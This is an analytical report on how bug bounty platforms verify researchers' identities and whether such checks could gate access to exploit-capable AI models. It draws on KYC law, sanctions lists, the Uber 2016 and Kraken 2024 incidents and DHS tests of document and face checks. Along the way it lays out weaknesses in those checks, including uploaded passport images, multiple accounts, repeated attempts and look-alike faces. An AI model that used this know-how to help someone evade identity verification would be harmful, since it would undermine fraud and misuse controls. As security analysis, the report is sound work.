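A W-8BEN has no line for where the work took place, so a platform would have to ask separately or notice clues in its records, such as several weeks of logins from Nevada. Login locations are not very reliable for security researchers, because many of them use VPNs that make them appear to be somewhere else.

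### What the payment account adds

Banks have to do much more. Under the US Customer Identification Program, a bank must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, then verify enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. It can choose to examine a document, consult a credit bureau or another database, or do both, but a bank examiner can ask to see its procedures and records.

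PayPal operates in the United States as a money transmitter, a business that moves money for others without being a bank. Cryptocurrency exchanges that handle customers' money are generally subject to the same rules. These companies must have an anti-money-laundering program that includes procedures for verifying customers' identities, but US law gives them more freedom than banks to decide what information to collect and when. A new account with a low balance may therefore have been checked less than an established one.

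EU law requires banks, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges to identify each customer when they begin an ongoing relationship, and to verify the customer's identity using documents or data from a reliable, independent source. They must also find out whether the customer is acting for someone else and keep monitoring the account. PayPal's main European company has a banking license in Luxembourg and is subject to these rules. Cole's bank follows US rules, Ana's follows EU rules, and Meera's follows Reserve Bank of India rules, which also require identity documents.

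HackerOne sees almost none of this work. A successful transfer shows that the account exists and can receive money, but not necessarily that it belongs to the researcher, because US law generally lets a receiving bank rely on the account number alone if it doesn't know that the name is wrong. If Cole enters his roommate's account number under his own name, HackerOne's payment may well arrive.

A transfer can reveal more in the euro area, where payment firms have had to compare the recipient's name with the account number before sending euros since October 2025, and warn the payer if they differ. The payer can still go ahead, and companies may opt out of the check when they send payments in batches. Whether HackerOne would see such a warning about Ana depends on which firm sends the euros and how.

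HackerOne learns even less from a payment to PayPal or a cryptocurrency wallet, where it has no account holder's name to compare.

### Whether bounty platforms must follow KYC law

Most bounty platforms probably don't have the same legal duties as a bank, even though they often call their ID checks "KYC". US identity rules apply to listed kinds of financial institution, and a bounty platform is not obviously one of them. The nearest category is money transmitter, since the platform takes money from the shop and sends it to Ana. But US rules exempt a business that moves money only as an integral part of another service it provides. A platform that runs the shop's program and reviews its bug reports has a good case for that exemption, although the US Treasury doesn't seem to have ruled on bug bounties.

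In Europe, the required checks depend more on how a platform arranges its payments. A platform that holds and forwards other people's money may need a payment license, which would require it to check identities. It can avoid this by having a licensed payment firm handle the money, but that firm may then be legally required to verify the researcher, even if the platform is not.

Platforms have other reasons to check identity. US sanctions law applies to every American company, and the government can fine a company for paying a prohibited person even if it didn't know who that person was. This gives HackerOne a strong reason to find out researchers' real names, though the law doesn't require it to collect a passport or a selfie. Tax law requires a form but usually no identity document. Banks and payment firms may require identity checks in their contracts with the platform, customers may want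 them too, and the platform has its own bans to enforce. When HackerOne attributes its payment-stage ID check to financial and regulatory obligations, it could well mean some combination of these rather than a direct KYC duty.

This difference affects how much an AI developer can rely on the label "KYC." A bank has to meet a legal minimum, and a regulator can inspect its work. A platform outside those rules can decide which vendor to use, which documents to accept, and whether to require a selfie. Its checks may be very careful, but the developer would have to look at the procedure to find out.

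## Bugcrowd and the cryptocurrency bounty platforms: similar checks at different moments

Bugcrowd asks for much the same evidence as HackerOne, and it now also does so before a researcher can submit to most paid programs. Platforms that pay in cryptocurrency often ask only after accepting a bug, and some programs require no evidence at all. Two researchers with similar earnings may therefore have given very different evidence to the companies that paid them.

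### Bugcrowd's check through Jumio

Suppose Ana also opens a Bugcrowd account. She starts the check from her account settings, which send her to Jumio, Bugcrowd's verification vendor. She first lines up her face with an oval on the screen and takes a color picture with her webcam. Nobody else can be in view, and nothing can cover her face. Jumio's page also has an option to upload an existing photo, but Bugcrowd warns that this always fails.

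Ana has more freedom with the document, which she can photograph with her webcam or phone or upload as a file from her computer. Jumio recognizes most passports, identity cards and driver's licenses, but the cards must be plastic, and she usually has to show both sides. The result normally arrives by email within minutes. She gets five attempts before she has to contact support, while HackerOne allows two failures in a row.

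The file upload looks like the weakest part of this procedure, because a saved image of a passport could come from an old hotel booking or a leaked database. HackerOne requires the physical original. If Ana uploaded a stranger's passport, the comparison with her live selfie should expose her, but if she had first edited her own face into the image, Jumio would have to detect the edit.

Bugcrowd encourages people with several nationalities to repeat the process for each one. A second passport may make them eligible for more work, since some customers restrict their programs by location or security clearance. But the extra check is voluntary, so Bugcrowd may know only the nationality a researcher chose to show.

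Bugcrowd's *Privacy Policy* (2026) also allows Jumio to use what it collects to improve its own services, including through machine learning. Where the law requires it, Bugcrowd keeps biometric information for at most a year. After that, it may have no stored face to compare with the person using the account.

### Blocking a second account

Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* allow one account per person and forbid using or taking over someone else's. The ID check helps enforce this. If Ana tries to verify a second account with the same passport, Bugcrowd automatically blocks the attempt, even if it has banned her first account.

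Bugcrowd hasn't explained what it compares. If the system compares only passport numbers, Ana could get around it with her driver's license or a renewed passport. Bugbop, a smaller platform, is more open about its method. Its *Identity Verification* describes keeping a "one-way fingerprint" of the document number and of the researcher's name and date of birth. A fingerprint is a code computed from these details, and the same details always produce the same code, so Bugbop can spot a repeat without storing the details themselves. Ana's license would have a new number but the same name and birth date, so Bugbop should still recognize her.

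Neither method works against someone the platform banned before seeing their ID. Bugcrowd has no document on file for that person, so they can now verify as a new user.

### From penalty to entry requirement

In March 2026, Bugcrowd still used identity checks mainly as a penalty. Its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, and it blamed people who submitted AI-generated reports without checking them. Bugcrowd announced that anyone with ten or more invalid reports would have to verify their identity before submitting again. Anyone it had banned for "submission farming" (sending in reports in bulk) would have to verify their identity as part of an appeal.

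Some of the offenders were security companies. According to Bugcrowd, they repeatedly sent vague reports from several accounts and used its verdicts to train their AI systems to tell valid findings from invalid ones.

In May, Bugcrowd extended the requirement to everyone who submits to its public and private managed bug bounty programs. It exempts VDPs and what it calls on-demand programs. Bugcrowd says that people were using new or rotating accounts to evade bans and spread out their submissions, and that it wants to reduce poor reports from these accounts.

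The rule should work better against individuals than against those companies. An individual has perhaps two or three usable ID documents, but a company with 30 employees could have each of them verify an account honestly and then run the same software through all 30 accounts. That would break Bugcrowd's rules, but the ID check wouldn't reveal it.

Researchers whom Bugcrowd has already verified for payment or for a background check don't have to repeat the process, so a check made for paying people now serves as an entry check. This seems reasonable for Bugcrowd's purpose of stopping people from cycling through accounts, which requires knowing who is behind each one. The payment check already established that, and Bugcrowd has its own record of the result, so it doesn't have to trust another company's.

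Bugcrowd describes its check as a one-time process, while HackerOne's lapses after 12 months. An account that Bugcrowd verified for a payment years ago can therefore still count as verified, even if someone else is using it now.

The completed status also covers people with very different records. Researchers who verified to collect a bounty had normally found a flaw worth paying for, while someone who verified in June 2026 to submit a first report may never have found anything. An AI developer that saw only the status could not tell them apart.

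Bugcrowd also doesn't rely on ID alone for sensitive work. In an undated question-and-answer page, it describes letting researchers into public, then private, then restricted programs as they build a record. Its standing group of penetration testers, who attack a customer's systems by arrangement, must also pass ID and location checks, show certifications or training, supply references and sit interviews, then serve a probationary period. For some customers, Bugcrowd routes testers through a gateway that records who has accessed which systems and can cut off one person without stopping the rest. The gateway is much closer to what an AI developer needs, because it lets somebody see what an approved person is doing and intervene.

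### Which names and countries Bugcrowd screens

The same page says that Bugcrowd's payment system automatically disqualifies researchers from banned countries, and it names four sources for this:

- OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office
- The European Union
- OSFI, Canada's bank regulator, which has issued lists of names under Canadian and UN anti-terrorism rules
- HMT, the UK Treasury

The page calls ID verification "optional", so it must predate the 2026 rule, and the screening may have changed since.

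Bugcrowd's wording is a little puzzling, because these watchlists mostly name people and organizations, while Bugcrowd writes about excluding countries. A country test and a name search can give opposite results. A ban on Iran would exclude a student in Tehran who is on no watchlist. It would miss a sanctioned Russian hacker who verified with a Cypriot passport, whom a name search might catch. Bugcrowd may well do both, but the country test is the only one it clearly promises.

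Intigriti, a Belgian platform, checks wanted lists as well as sanctions lists. Its *Monitored Lists* (2025) includes wanted lists from the FBI, Interpol, dozens of police forces and the Utah Insurance Department. Two of the lists come from the US State Department and name people and organizations linked to malicious cyber activity. An older Intigriti page, *Identity verification*, describes repeating the sanctions check before every payout, which could catch a researcher sanctioned after joining.

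An AI developer would probably care more about an FBI warrant for hacking than about most sanctions. But a wanted list contains only suspects the police have identified and chosen to name publicly.

### HackenProof: ID for some withdrawals

HackenProof, run by an Estonian company, specializes in cryptocurrency projects. A hunter can open an account without giving a real name. Under HackenProof's *Terms and Conditions* (2026), each user instead declares that they are an adult and not a citizen or resident of any of 18 countries and territories. The list includes North Korea, Iran and Russia, but also Fiji, Guam and Vanuatu. The last three are probably there because the EU has blacklisted them over tax, which has little to do with whether their residents can be trusted with a security flaw.

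HackenProof credits rewards in USDC, and the hunter can withdraw 100 USDC or more to a wallet. HackenProof's *KYC* requires an identity check in three cases:

- The researcher is a tax resident of the EU and wants to withdraw a reward.
- The company whose program it is asks for the check after approving a report.
- The program gives access to its code only to people who have passed.

Ana, who pays tax in Portugal, would have to pass the check before withdrawing anything, while Meera, in Kochi, could take the same reward for the same flaw without showing ID unless the company asked for it. HackenProof doesn't explain why it singles out EU residents, but the likely reason is that EU law requires online platforms to report these residents' earnings to tax authorities. The check therefore depends on where a hunter pays tax, not on how dangerous they might be. Someone could also try to avoid it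 by claiming to live elsewhere, and HackenProof might have no document showing otherwise.

When HackenProof requires the check, its support team sends a link to AMLBot, an outside vendor. The hunter must turn off any VPN and use the email address on their HackenProof account. They get two free attempts and pay $3 for each one after that. Changing the email address cancels the verification, and moving it to the new address costs another $3. Tying the result to an email address does little to stop someone from selling a verified account, since the seller can hand over the mailbox too.

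HackenProof's basic check covers an identity document, a selfie with a liveness test, age, and country. Demirska's *No Anonymous Risk* lists sanctions screening and proof of address as additions for programs that want enhanced checks. HackenProof puts a public KYC label on the profile of anyone who completes verification. Like HackerOne's green badge, the label alone doesn't show that someone was screened for sanctions. Companies may also use their own vendor, in which case HackenProof might never hold the documents.

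### Immunefi: each project sets its own rule

Immunefi hosts bounty programs for cryptocurrency projects. Many of these programs protect smart contracts, which are blockchain software that holds and moves money automatically. Each project decides whether hunters must pass a KYC check. Immunefi's *Rules* forbid multiple accounts and false KYC information on every program, and a hunter who doesn't supply required information within a reasonable time may lose the payment.

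In the bounty program for its own systems, Immunefi may ask any hunter for their country of residence before paying. It asks for government ID only for critical flaws, and only after confirming that the flaw is real. An outside service must then complete the ID check before Immunefi pays.

This threshold depends on severity, so it doesn't always match the size of the payout. Some critical flaws in Immunefi's website pay $5,000 and require ID, while a flaw in its smart contracts one grade below critical can pay up to $10,000 without ID.

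Other projects ask for less. Infinex, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, offered between $50,000 and $1 million for a critical smart contract flaw and required no KYC information for payment, according to Immunefi's *Infinex* (2024), as updated in January 2025. It still barred anyone on OFAC's main sanctions list. Without a name, Infinex could only take the hunter's word or compare the wallet with the cryptocurrency addresses OFAC lists, and a sanctioned hunter could get past that comparison by using a new wallet.

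Paying in cryptocurrency doesn't force a platform to work this way. Cantina's *Bounties Terms of Use* require every researcher to pass KYC and OFAC screening before being paid. Projects disagree about whether ID checks are right. In 2023, DL News reported that supporters saw them as unavoidable under tax and anti-money-laundering rules, while others thought they betrayed the privacy that had drawn people to cryptocurrency. Oliver Hörr of Hats Finance, another bounty platform, argued that nobody should impose KYC on bug bounties.

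### What the payer knows without ID

Suppose Meera reports a serious flaw to a project like Infinex under the name "monsoon", and the project sends $60,000 in USDC to her wallet. The project and the platform have her email address, her messages, her wallet address and perhaps the IP addresses she logged in from. She may also have told them her country. They don't have her name, and they can't rule out that monsoon is several people or someone they previously banned.

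They do know that monsoon can find serious flaws, and that in this case monsoon reported one for a reward when it might have been possible to steal the money. Many verified newcomers on Bugcrowd can offer no such evidence. The choice was not entirely selfless, since $60,000 that a hunter can keep openly may be worth more than a larger stolen sum. An AI developer that gave monsoon access based on this record would also have little identifying information to act on if monsoon later misused the model.

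The payment also leaves a trail, because USDC moves on public ledgers where anyone can follow it from wallet to wallet. In 2022, Intigriti's chief executive, Stijn Jans, nevertheless included cryptocurrency among the "non-traceable" methods his platform didn't support, as The Stack's *HackerOne apologises to Ukrainian hackers* reported. The difficulty is attaching a name to a wallet. If Meera sells her USDC through an exchange that has identified her, the exchange can connect her to the wallet. The police may be able to compel it to do so, but the platform usually can't. If she spends the money directly or passes it to a friend, there may be no record linking her to the wallet.

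A researcher who uses a pseudonym in public may still have identified themselves to the payer. Immunefi's *Welcome to Web3, cybersecurity’s most rewarding frontier* lists its biggest rewards by username, including $10 million to satya0x for a flaw in Wormhole, a service that moves assets between blockchains. Wormhole may still have seen satya0x's passport. A code auditor who works under the name Alphasoup told DL News that every large bounty they had received had required their identity in some way. An AI developer shown a famous username and a large payment would have to ask the project that paid what it had checked.

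### Has mandatory ID reduced poor reports?

Neither Bugcrowd nor HackerOne appears to have published any result showing that mandatory ID reduced poor reports or repeat accounts. When Bugcrowd announced its rule, it promised to monitor the effects of its changes, but it doesn't seem to have released figures.

The best available clue is how Bugcrowd changed its other limits. In May, it limited researchers without a proven record to five open reports at a time, according to its *Submission Limits for MBB Programs*. It has since become stricter with beginners. Its *Submission Limit* allows a new account only one report awaiting review and six submissions a week. These limits last at least seven days and end once more than half of the account's reports prove valid. Established accounts whose accuracy drops below half are also limited to six submissions a week.

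Bugcrowd attributes the one-report limit to a "high influx of new researchers", so requiring ID alone evidently did not solve the problem of too many reports. The ID requirement might still have stopped many repeat accounts, because the newcomers could all be different people.

Even a sharp fall in bad reports would be hard to attribute to the ID rule, because within a few months Bugcrowd also began banning bulk submitters, capping submissions and requiring a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated submissions. Comparing managed programs with VDPs wouldn't isolate the rule's effect, because VDPs are exempt from both the ID rule and the caps, and people who refuse to show ID may have moved to VDPs.

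The number of times Bugcrowd has blocked an ID because it belonged to another account would be more informative. It would show how often people tried to return with the same document, though it would not include people who gave up without trying or borrowed someone else's.

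## Uber in 2016 and Kraken in 2024: identifying a paid hacker after the fact

Identity checks may also make researchers accountable. If a platform knows a researcher's name, the police or a company they harmed can find them, and knowing this may keep them within the rules. Two disputes partly test this argument. In 2016, Uber paid $100,000 through HackerOne to two men whose names it didn't know. In 2024, people withdrew about $3 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken through three accounts, at least one of which Kraken had already tied to a named person.

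### Uber's stolen data and the $100,000

In autumn 2016, Vasile Mereacre of Toronto and Brandon Glover of Winter Springs, Florida, took email addresses and passwords leaked from other companies and tried them on GitHub, where programmers store code. At least one Uber employee had reused a password, so the pair got into Uber's private code and found a key to its Amazon Web Services storage. They passed the key to a more skilled hacker, who picked out the valuable files, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Florida Man And Canadian National Plead Guilty To Hacking/Extortion Conspiracy*. The files contained data on 57 million Uber users, including the license numbers of about 600,000 drivers.

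On November 14, Mereacre wrote to Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, under the name "John Doughs". Rob Fletcher, who ran Uber's bounty program, assumed it was a hoax. He asked for proof and tried to move the conversation to HackerOne. Mereacre sent back a sample of the stolen data that included Fletcher's details, as Courthouse News reported from Sullivan's trial.

The hackers wanted at least $100,000. Uber's nominal maximum bounty was $10,000, and its rules specifically prohibited researchers from using an Amazon key to copy user data. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was already investigating Uber over a 2014 breach in which someone found an Amazon key on GitHub. Sullivan had testified to the FTC under oath ten days before the email arrived.

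Uber agreed on November 16 to pay $100,000 in bitcoin. In return, the hackers had to delete the data and sign a nondisclosure agreement that falsely stated they had taken no data. Mereacre signed as "John Doughs" and, when Uber objected, signed again as "William Loafman", according to Courthouse News' *Former Uber general counsel testifies ex-security chief downplayed 2016 data breach*. Uber paid $50,000 on December 8 and the rest on December 14. Mereacre told Uber that he had deleted the data, but it was still on his hard drive. He removed it later because it took up too much space.

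### Did HackerOne's check or Uber's staff find the names?

After Uber disclosed the breach in November 2017, iTnews' *Uber hacker is a 20 yr-old Florida man* quoted HackerOne's chief executive, Marten Mickos, as saying that HackerOne receives identifying information on a W-9 or W-8BEN tax form before it pays any award. Mickos was describing the general rule and declined to discuss individual customers, so his statement doesn't show that HackerOne knew who the Uber hackers were.

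However, an FBI agent's affidavit, filed with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Summons in a Criminal Case* (2020), reports that Mereacre tried to open a HackerOne account to collect the money. HackerOne rejected his application because he used a fake name and a fake Social Security number. Mereacre said he was surprised when Uber bypassed the requirements and paid him anyway, and he took this as a sign of how badly Uber wanted to keep the breach quiet.

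This evidence is secondhand, because the agent was repeating what a man who had pleaded guilty told investigators. The man's account also helped the prosecution's case that Uber had arranged a cover-up. But it is consistent with the trial testimony of John Flynn, a senior Uber security officer, who said a HackerOne account would have required a Social Security number, according to Courthouse News.

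The court evidence doesn't establish what happened to the tax form. HackerOne might have waived it, accepted a second one with more convincing false details, or taken one from somebody other than the hackers. Mickos's statement would be literally true in the last two cases, because the identifying information a platform receives can be false. Following the tax rules wouldn't necessarily have exposed the lie, because the IRS has no matching service for the W-8BEN, the form a Canadian like Mereacre would normally complete.

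Uber's own staff did find the hackers' names, and Mat Henley, who led the search, described how in testimony covered by Courthouse News' *Former Uber security chief details hunt for hackers behind 2016 data breach*. The hackers had hidden their location behind a virtual private network, but when they signed the nondisclosure agreement electronically, the signing service recorded an internet address that didn't seem to change. The address belonged to a hosting company in Florida, which named its customer, a man in India. Henley's team then discovered that the man ran a small hosting business and that the traffic came from one of his clients.

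The client, who used the name Liquid Sigma, had offered a reward on a hacker forum in February 2015 to anyone who could crack a scrambled password. The winner displayed a Bitcoin address in their forum signature, so Henley could find the reward payment on the public ledger and see which wallet had sent it. He looked up that wallet in a leaked list of Bitcoin addresses and found an email address that led to Glover. By December 16, he had Glover's name and home address.

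Henley emailed Glover on January 2, 2017, addressing him as "Brandon" to let him know he was no longer anonymous. An Uber representative met Glover at his home the next day and Mereacre at a Toronto hotel restaurant on January 5. Both men admitted what they had done and signed the agreement again in their real names.

Uber's investigation therefore identified the hackers only after Uber had paid them in full. This happened in January according to the affidavit and in mid-December according to Henley, both after the second payment. HackerOne might have held some useful detail that never came up in court, but if it had held a true name, Henley's team would hardly have needed weeks to find one.

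Sullivan's defense suggested that Uber had used the bounty program to learn who the hackers were, and two of iTnews' sources gave the same reason for the payment. The argument has some merit, because the hackers signed the agreement to get the money and the signature exposed the internet address. But the signature and the Bitcoin ledger helped because the hackers had been careless, and the payment Henley traced on the ledger was a forum payment from the year before, not Uber's.

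When Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in 2017, Sullivan emailed him an account of the incident. According to Courthouse News, Khosrowshahi testified that he took it to mean Uber had learned the hacker's real name before paying. That order of events would have made the payment look much more like an ordinary bounty.

If Mereacre's account is right, the ID check worked when HackerOne refused his application, but HackerOne's customer then found a way around the refusal. HackerOne now tells customers that they can't waive a researcher's ID check. An AI developer relying on any platform's check would need to know who can override it and whether the platform records overrides.

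### The prosecutions

Glover and Mereacre pleaded guilty in October 2019 to conspiracy to commit extortion involving computers, which carries up to five years in prison. Neither had been sentenced when Mereacre testified against Sullivan in September 2022. Dissent suspected that prosecutors had delayed sentencing to secure their cooperation (*Vasile Mereacre testifies against former Uber security chief in criminal trial*, 2022).

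Their pleas also covered an attempt to get money from LinkedIn. On December 11, 2016, between Uber's two payments, they emailed LinkedIn a sample of more than 90,000 user accounts stolen from its training site, Lynda.com, and boasted that another big company had already paid them. LinkedIn tried to get the sender to enroll with a third party to negotiate payment, hoping to identify the sender and tell the police. The hackers stopped replying in January 2017, and LinkedIn never paid.

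Sullivan's case took much longer. Khosrowshahi fired him in November 2017, and prosecutors charged him in August 2020. In October 2022, a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony (knowingly concealing a serious crime). The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office. Prosecutors had asked for 15 months in prison.

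Sullivan's lawyers presented the payment as a success. In *Opening Brief for Appellant Joseph Sullivan*, Cariello, Swaminathan and Hammonds (2023) argued that Uber had protected its drivers' data and that 31 employees, including the chief executive, knew about the incident. They also argued that Uber's bounty agreement had authorized the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal.

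The appeals court disagreed. Writing for a unanimous panel, McKeown (2025) held in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* that whether access was authorized depends on the permission in place when it happened. A company can't make a break-in legal by signing a contract with the intruder later. If it could, the court reasoned, hackers could steal data and demand immunity along with a ransom. A company could also withdraw permission retroactively, which might make honest researchers criminals for work they had been allowed to do. The court left open whether a bounty program can authorize access in advance. It amended its opinion in November 2025 without changing the result, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Sullivan's case on June 29, 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

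The ruling means that a payment record doesn't prove the recipient's hacking was legal. The $100,000 award was by far the largest Uber had ever made through its program, and an AI developer who saw only that figure might have taken the recipient for one of the best researchers on HackerOne. Mereacre and Glover had found a serious weakness, but they committed a felony to do it, and it remained a felony even after Uber paid them and they signed the agreement with their real names.

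### Kraken's $3 million

Kraken, like other exchanges, checks customers' identities when they open accounts, so it already had at least one name on file when its dispute began. Nick Percoco, its chief security officer, gave Kraken's account in a series of posts on X on June 19, 2024. Ten days earlier, a researcher had reported a flaw that let customers receive credit for a deposit they had started but not completed, then withdraw real cryptocurrency against that credit. Kraken contained the problem within about an hour.

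Kraken then found that three accounts had used the flaw within a few days of each other. One had passed KYC in the name of a self-described security researcher. According to Percoco, this person had credited the account with $4, which would have been enough to prove the flaw and earn a large bounty. But the researcher also told two colleagues about the flaw, and they used it to generate far larger sums. The group withdrew nearly $3 million, which came from Kraken's own funds, not its customers' balances.

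Kraken's bounty rules required researchers to take no more than they needed to prove a flaw, show their work and immediately return anything they took. Percoco said the first report left out the large withdrawals. When Kraken asked for a full account and its money back, the researchers wanted a call with its business development team and an estimate of the damage the flaw could have caused. Percoco called this extortion and said Kraken was treating it as a criminal matter. He didn't name the researchers' company.

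CertiK, a firm that audits blockchain software, identified itself the same day. It said its staff had been testing whether Kraken would notice large false deposits and withdrawals, and that several days of tests had set off no alarm. By CertiK's account, a $4 credit would have proved the coding error but not shown whether Kraken could stop a serious theft. CertiK also denied asking for a bounty. It accused Kraken's security team of threatening individual CertiK employees and demanding the wrong amount of cryptocurrency by an unreasonable deadline, without giving an address to send it to.

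The next day, Percoco confirmed that Kraken had recovered its money, minus a small amount lost to fees. No criminal charges appear to have followed, and no court has ruled on which account is right. The two sides agree on the most important facts: CertiK's people used the flaw to withdraw large sums and later returned them. Testing an alarm is a legitimate purpose, but a tester would normally get permission before moving millions of dollars, and CertiK doesn't seem to have had it.

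### What a name did in each case

The argument for accountability is that a recorded identity should help someone find a person after misuse, and that knowing this should discourage people from misuse in the first place.

Kraken could identify a person from its KYC records, but it probably didn't need them. The researcher had reported the flaw and was already talking to Kraken, and CertiK came forward by itself. KYC would have mattered much more if the three account holders had taken the money and said nothing. KYC alone probably doesn't explain the quick repayment either. CertiK's business depends on its reputation for security, and Kraken had just publicly accused the firm's then-unnamed researchers of extortion.

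The Uber case shows that finding someone without a recorded name can take a lot of work, and that little may happen even after a company has the name. Uber knew both men's identities by early January 2017 but kept the breach from the authorities until that November, and a grand jury indicted them in August 2018. According to the FBI affidavit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, prompt reporting might have prevented thefts from other companies. A name on file can lead to a prosecution only if whoever holds it is willing to hand it over, and a company embarrassed by its own failure may prefer not to. An AI developer could also be tempted to withhold a name if a user it had approved attacked someone with its model.

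A payout check also identifies only the people who give their names. Mereacre and Glover had promised part of the bounty to the third hacker, whom they never mentioned to Uber and who had his own copy of the data. Even a perfect check on the two recipients would have missed him. They asked him to delete his copy, but Glover told investigators that he didn't know whether the third hacker had done so. Identifying a hacker can also come too late to undo the harm. Kraken could get its money back, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of 57 million records. The damage from a misused AI model could easily be as hard to reverse as the Uber breach.

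Deterrence is harder to judge and depends on when the check happens. Uber's hackers had stolen the data before anyone asked who they were, so a check at payment came too late to deter the theft, though it could still discourage them from collecting the money. Mereacre testified that he used a false name because he knew they had obtained the data illegally. He tried to pass HackerOne's check with invented details before Uber removed the obstacle.

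The failed attempt on LinkedIn is the best evidence in either case that identification can discourage someone. The pair broke off contact after LinkedIn asked them to enroll with a third party, which might have revealed who they were. Uber's representatives had also visited them that month. Either event could have scared them off, and both involved being identified. Or they may have decided that LinkedIn wasn't going to pay.

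Kraken's arrangement was better for deterrence than Uber's because Kraken checked identity before the hack. The self-described researcher used an account that Kraken had tied to their name and must have known that Kraken could find them. If Percoco's version is right, this didn't stop them from helping to take $3 million. If CertiK's is right, the researchers had no reason to hide, since they considered their tests legitimate. Deterrence works only on people who think they are doing something wrong or expect to be punished for it, so it does little about a professional who sincerely believes that a test justifies more than its target would allow.

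An AI developer can also check identity before granting access. Approved users would then know from the start that the developer has their names, which should deter misuse better than a check at payment. But deterrence also depends on users expecting the developer to connect an attack with their account. Kraken could do this easily because the withdrawals came from accounts on its own exchange. If someone uses a model to write an exploit and then runs it from a rented server, the victim may never learn which model or account was used.

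### Why two cases don't give a rate

We can't tell from these two cases how often identified researchers misbehave without knowing how many identified researchers there are. The cases are also well known because they went badly. There would be no record of a researcher who considered keeping stolen data but decided against it because HackerOne had their passport, or of one who misused a flaw and got away with it.

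Neither case involves the people an AI developer would most like to know about, those who honestly passed a modern payout check and then abused the trust it gave them. Uber's hackers apparently failed HackerOne's check and got paid only because Uber found a way around it. The Kraken researcher had passed an exchange's customer check, which serves a different purpose from a bounty platform's.

HackerOne and Bugcrowd could come closer to an answer by using their own records to calculate the share of verified researchers they have banned for extortion, for testing outside a program's scope or for keeping data. A fair comparison with unverified researchers would be harder, because those researchers now mostly use disclosure programs that don't pay, where they have less to gain by making threats. HackerOne's figures from before and after it required ID would help, provided it had looked equally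 hard for misconduct in both periods.

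## False documents and rented identities: when the verified person is not the user

A name on file leads investigators to the right person only if that person is using the account. The applicant may have passed the check with a false document or a false face, or someone else may be using the account after its owner passed honestly with a genuine document. Better forgery detection can reduce the number of false documents and faces that pass, and governments have measured how well it works, but it does not stop verified owners from lending or selling their accounts.

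### How the US government tests remote checks

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run the most detailed public tests of remote identity checks. Its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration began in 2023. A follow-up, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, ran from July 2025 to January 2026, according to *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), a webinar by Microblink, a vendor that took part. In both rounds, a test center in Maryland tested separate products on each of three parts of the check: telling real documents from fakes, matching a selfie to the portrait on a document, and detecting whether the face before the camera was live.

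Any identity-checking product can reject something genuine or accept something false. *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes login and identity standards, defines the rates of both errors for documents. Vendors can usually lower one rate by letting the other rise, so neither means much alone.

DHS published the results under code numbers, and some vendors, mostly those with good results, later revealed which number was theirs. Veriff, Jumio and Persona are not among the vendors that the trade publication Biometric Update identifies, so nobody can tell from the DHS figures how often HackerOne's or Bugcrowd's check goes wrong. The figures do show how much products on the same market can differ.

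### Fake documents

In the first round, DHS tested 12 products on 1,000 genuine ID cards from US states and 1,000 fakes. It never released detailed results, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. DHS reported that performance depended on the issuing state and the phone that took the picture, and it recommended choosing products with error rates below 10%.

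The second round was more open. DHS tested seven products, using fakes that its own investigators' forensic laboratory helped supply, and set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each kind of error. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven products accepted too many fakes to meet the minimum, and four rejected too many genuine documents. Only Microblink's product met both minimums. The table compares it with two others, using exact rates from Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* for the two named vendors.

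| Product | Genuine documents rejected | Fake documents accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 3.15% | 0.88% |
| Incode | 0.6% | 13.79% |
| Unnamed (number 4) | More than 97% | More than 10% |

The unnamed product accepted fewer than 3% of the genuine documents, so a forger had a better chance of passing than an honest person. Microblink says in its webinar announcement that nearly half the products did no better than chance. The company has an interest in making its competitors look bad, but this product did worse than chance.

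Incode and Microblink both did well by the standards of the test but would suit different customers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants have fake documents. At the measured rates, Incode's product would turn away about 59 honest applicants and let through 14 fakes, while Microblink's would turn away about 312 honest applicants and let through one. A bounty platform could reasonably prefer Incode's rates, because it can deal with a false account that sends in poor reports later. An AI developer deciding who may use an exploit-capable model might accept turning away about 250 more honest people to keep out 13 users whose real names it doesn't know. The real share of applicants with fake documents is unknown and could be much lower than 1%.

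The number of attempts matters too. Bugcrowd allows five before a researcher has to contact support, which helps honest people who took a blurred picture. If attempts were independent, a fake with a 13.79% chance of passing each attempt would have about an even chance of passing at least once in five. The true figure should be lower, because the same fake will often fail for the same reason. A developer relying on someone else's check would still want to know how many times the applicant tried.

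Document checks are the weakest of the three parts in these tests, but only they can catch a fake passport that carries the forger's own portrait. Reading the signed data on the passport's chip or consulting the issuer's records would help much more than examining the picture more closely. DHS tested only US cards, so the results don't show how well any of these products would judge Ana's Portuguese passport or Meera's Indian one. (Biometric Update mentions Maryland and California, while Microblink says the IDs came from 24 states.)

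### Somebody else's face

Someone who presents a stranger's genuine document must pass a face match, which the better products make difficult. The second round of DHS's RIVR tests used 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 products met all of DHS's minimum standards and five met its stricter goals. Three products failed to match more than half of the genuine users to their own documents.

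The best products falsely matched two randomly chosen people in fewer than one in 10,000 comparisons. But somebody using another person's passport has a reason to choose one from a person of similar age and appearance. When DHS compared people from similar demographic groups, the typical product made 11 times as many false matches, and only seven of the 16 kept them to an acceptable level. The increase was tenfold in the first round. Good products still rarely make this mistake. The vendor Shufti says its product made 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons between demographically similar people, or one in 5,000.

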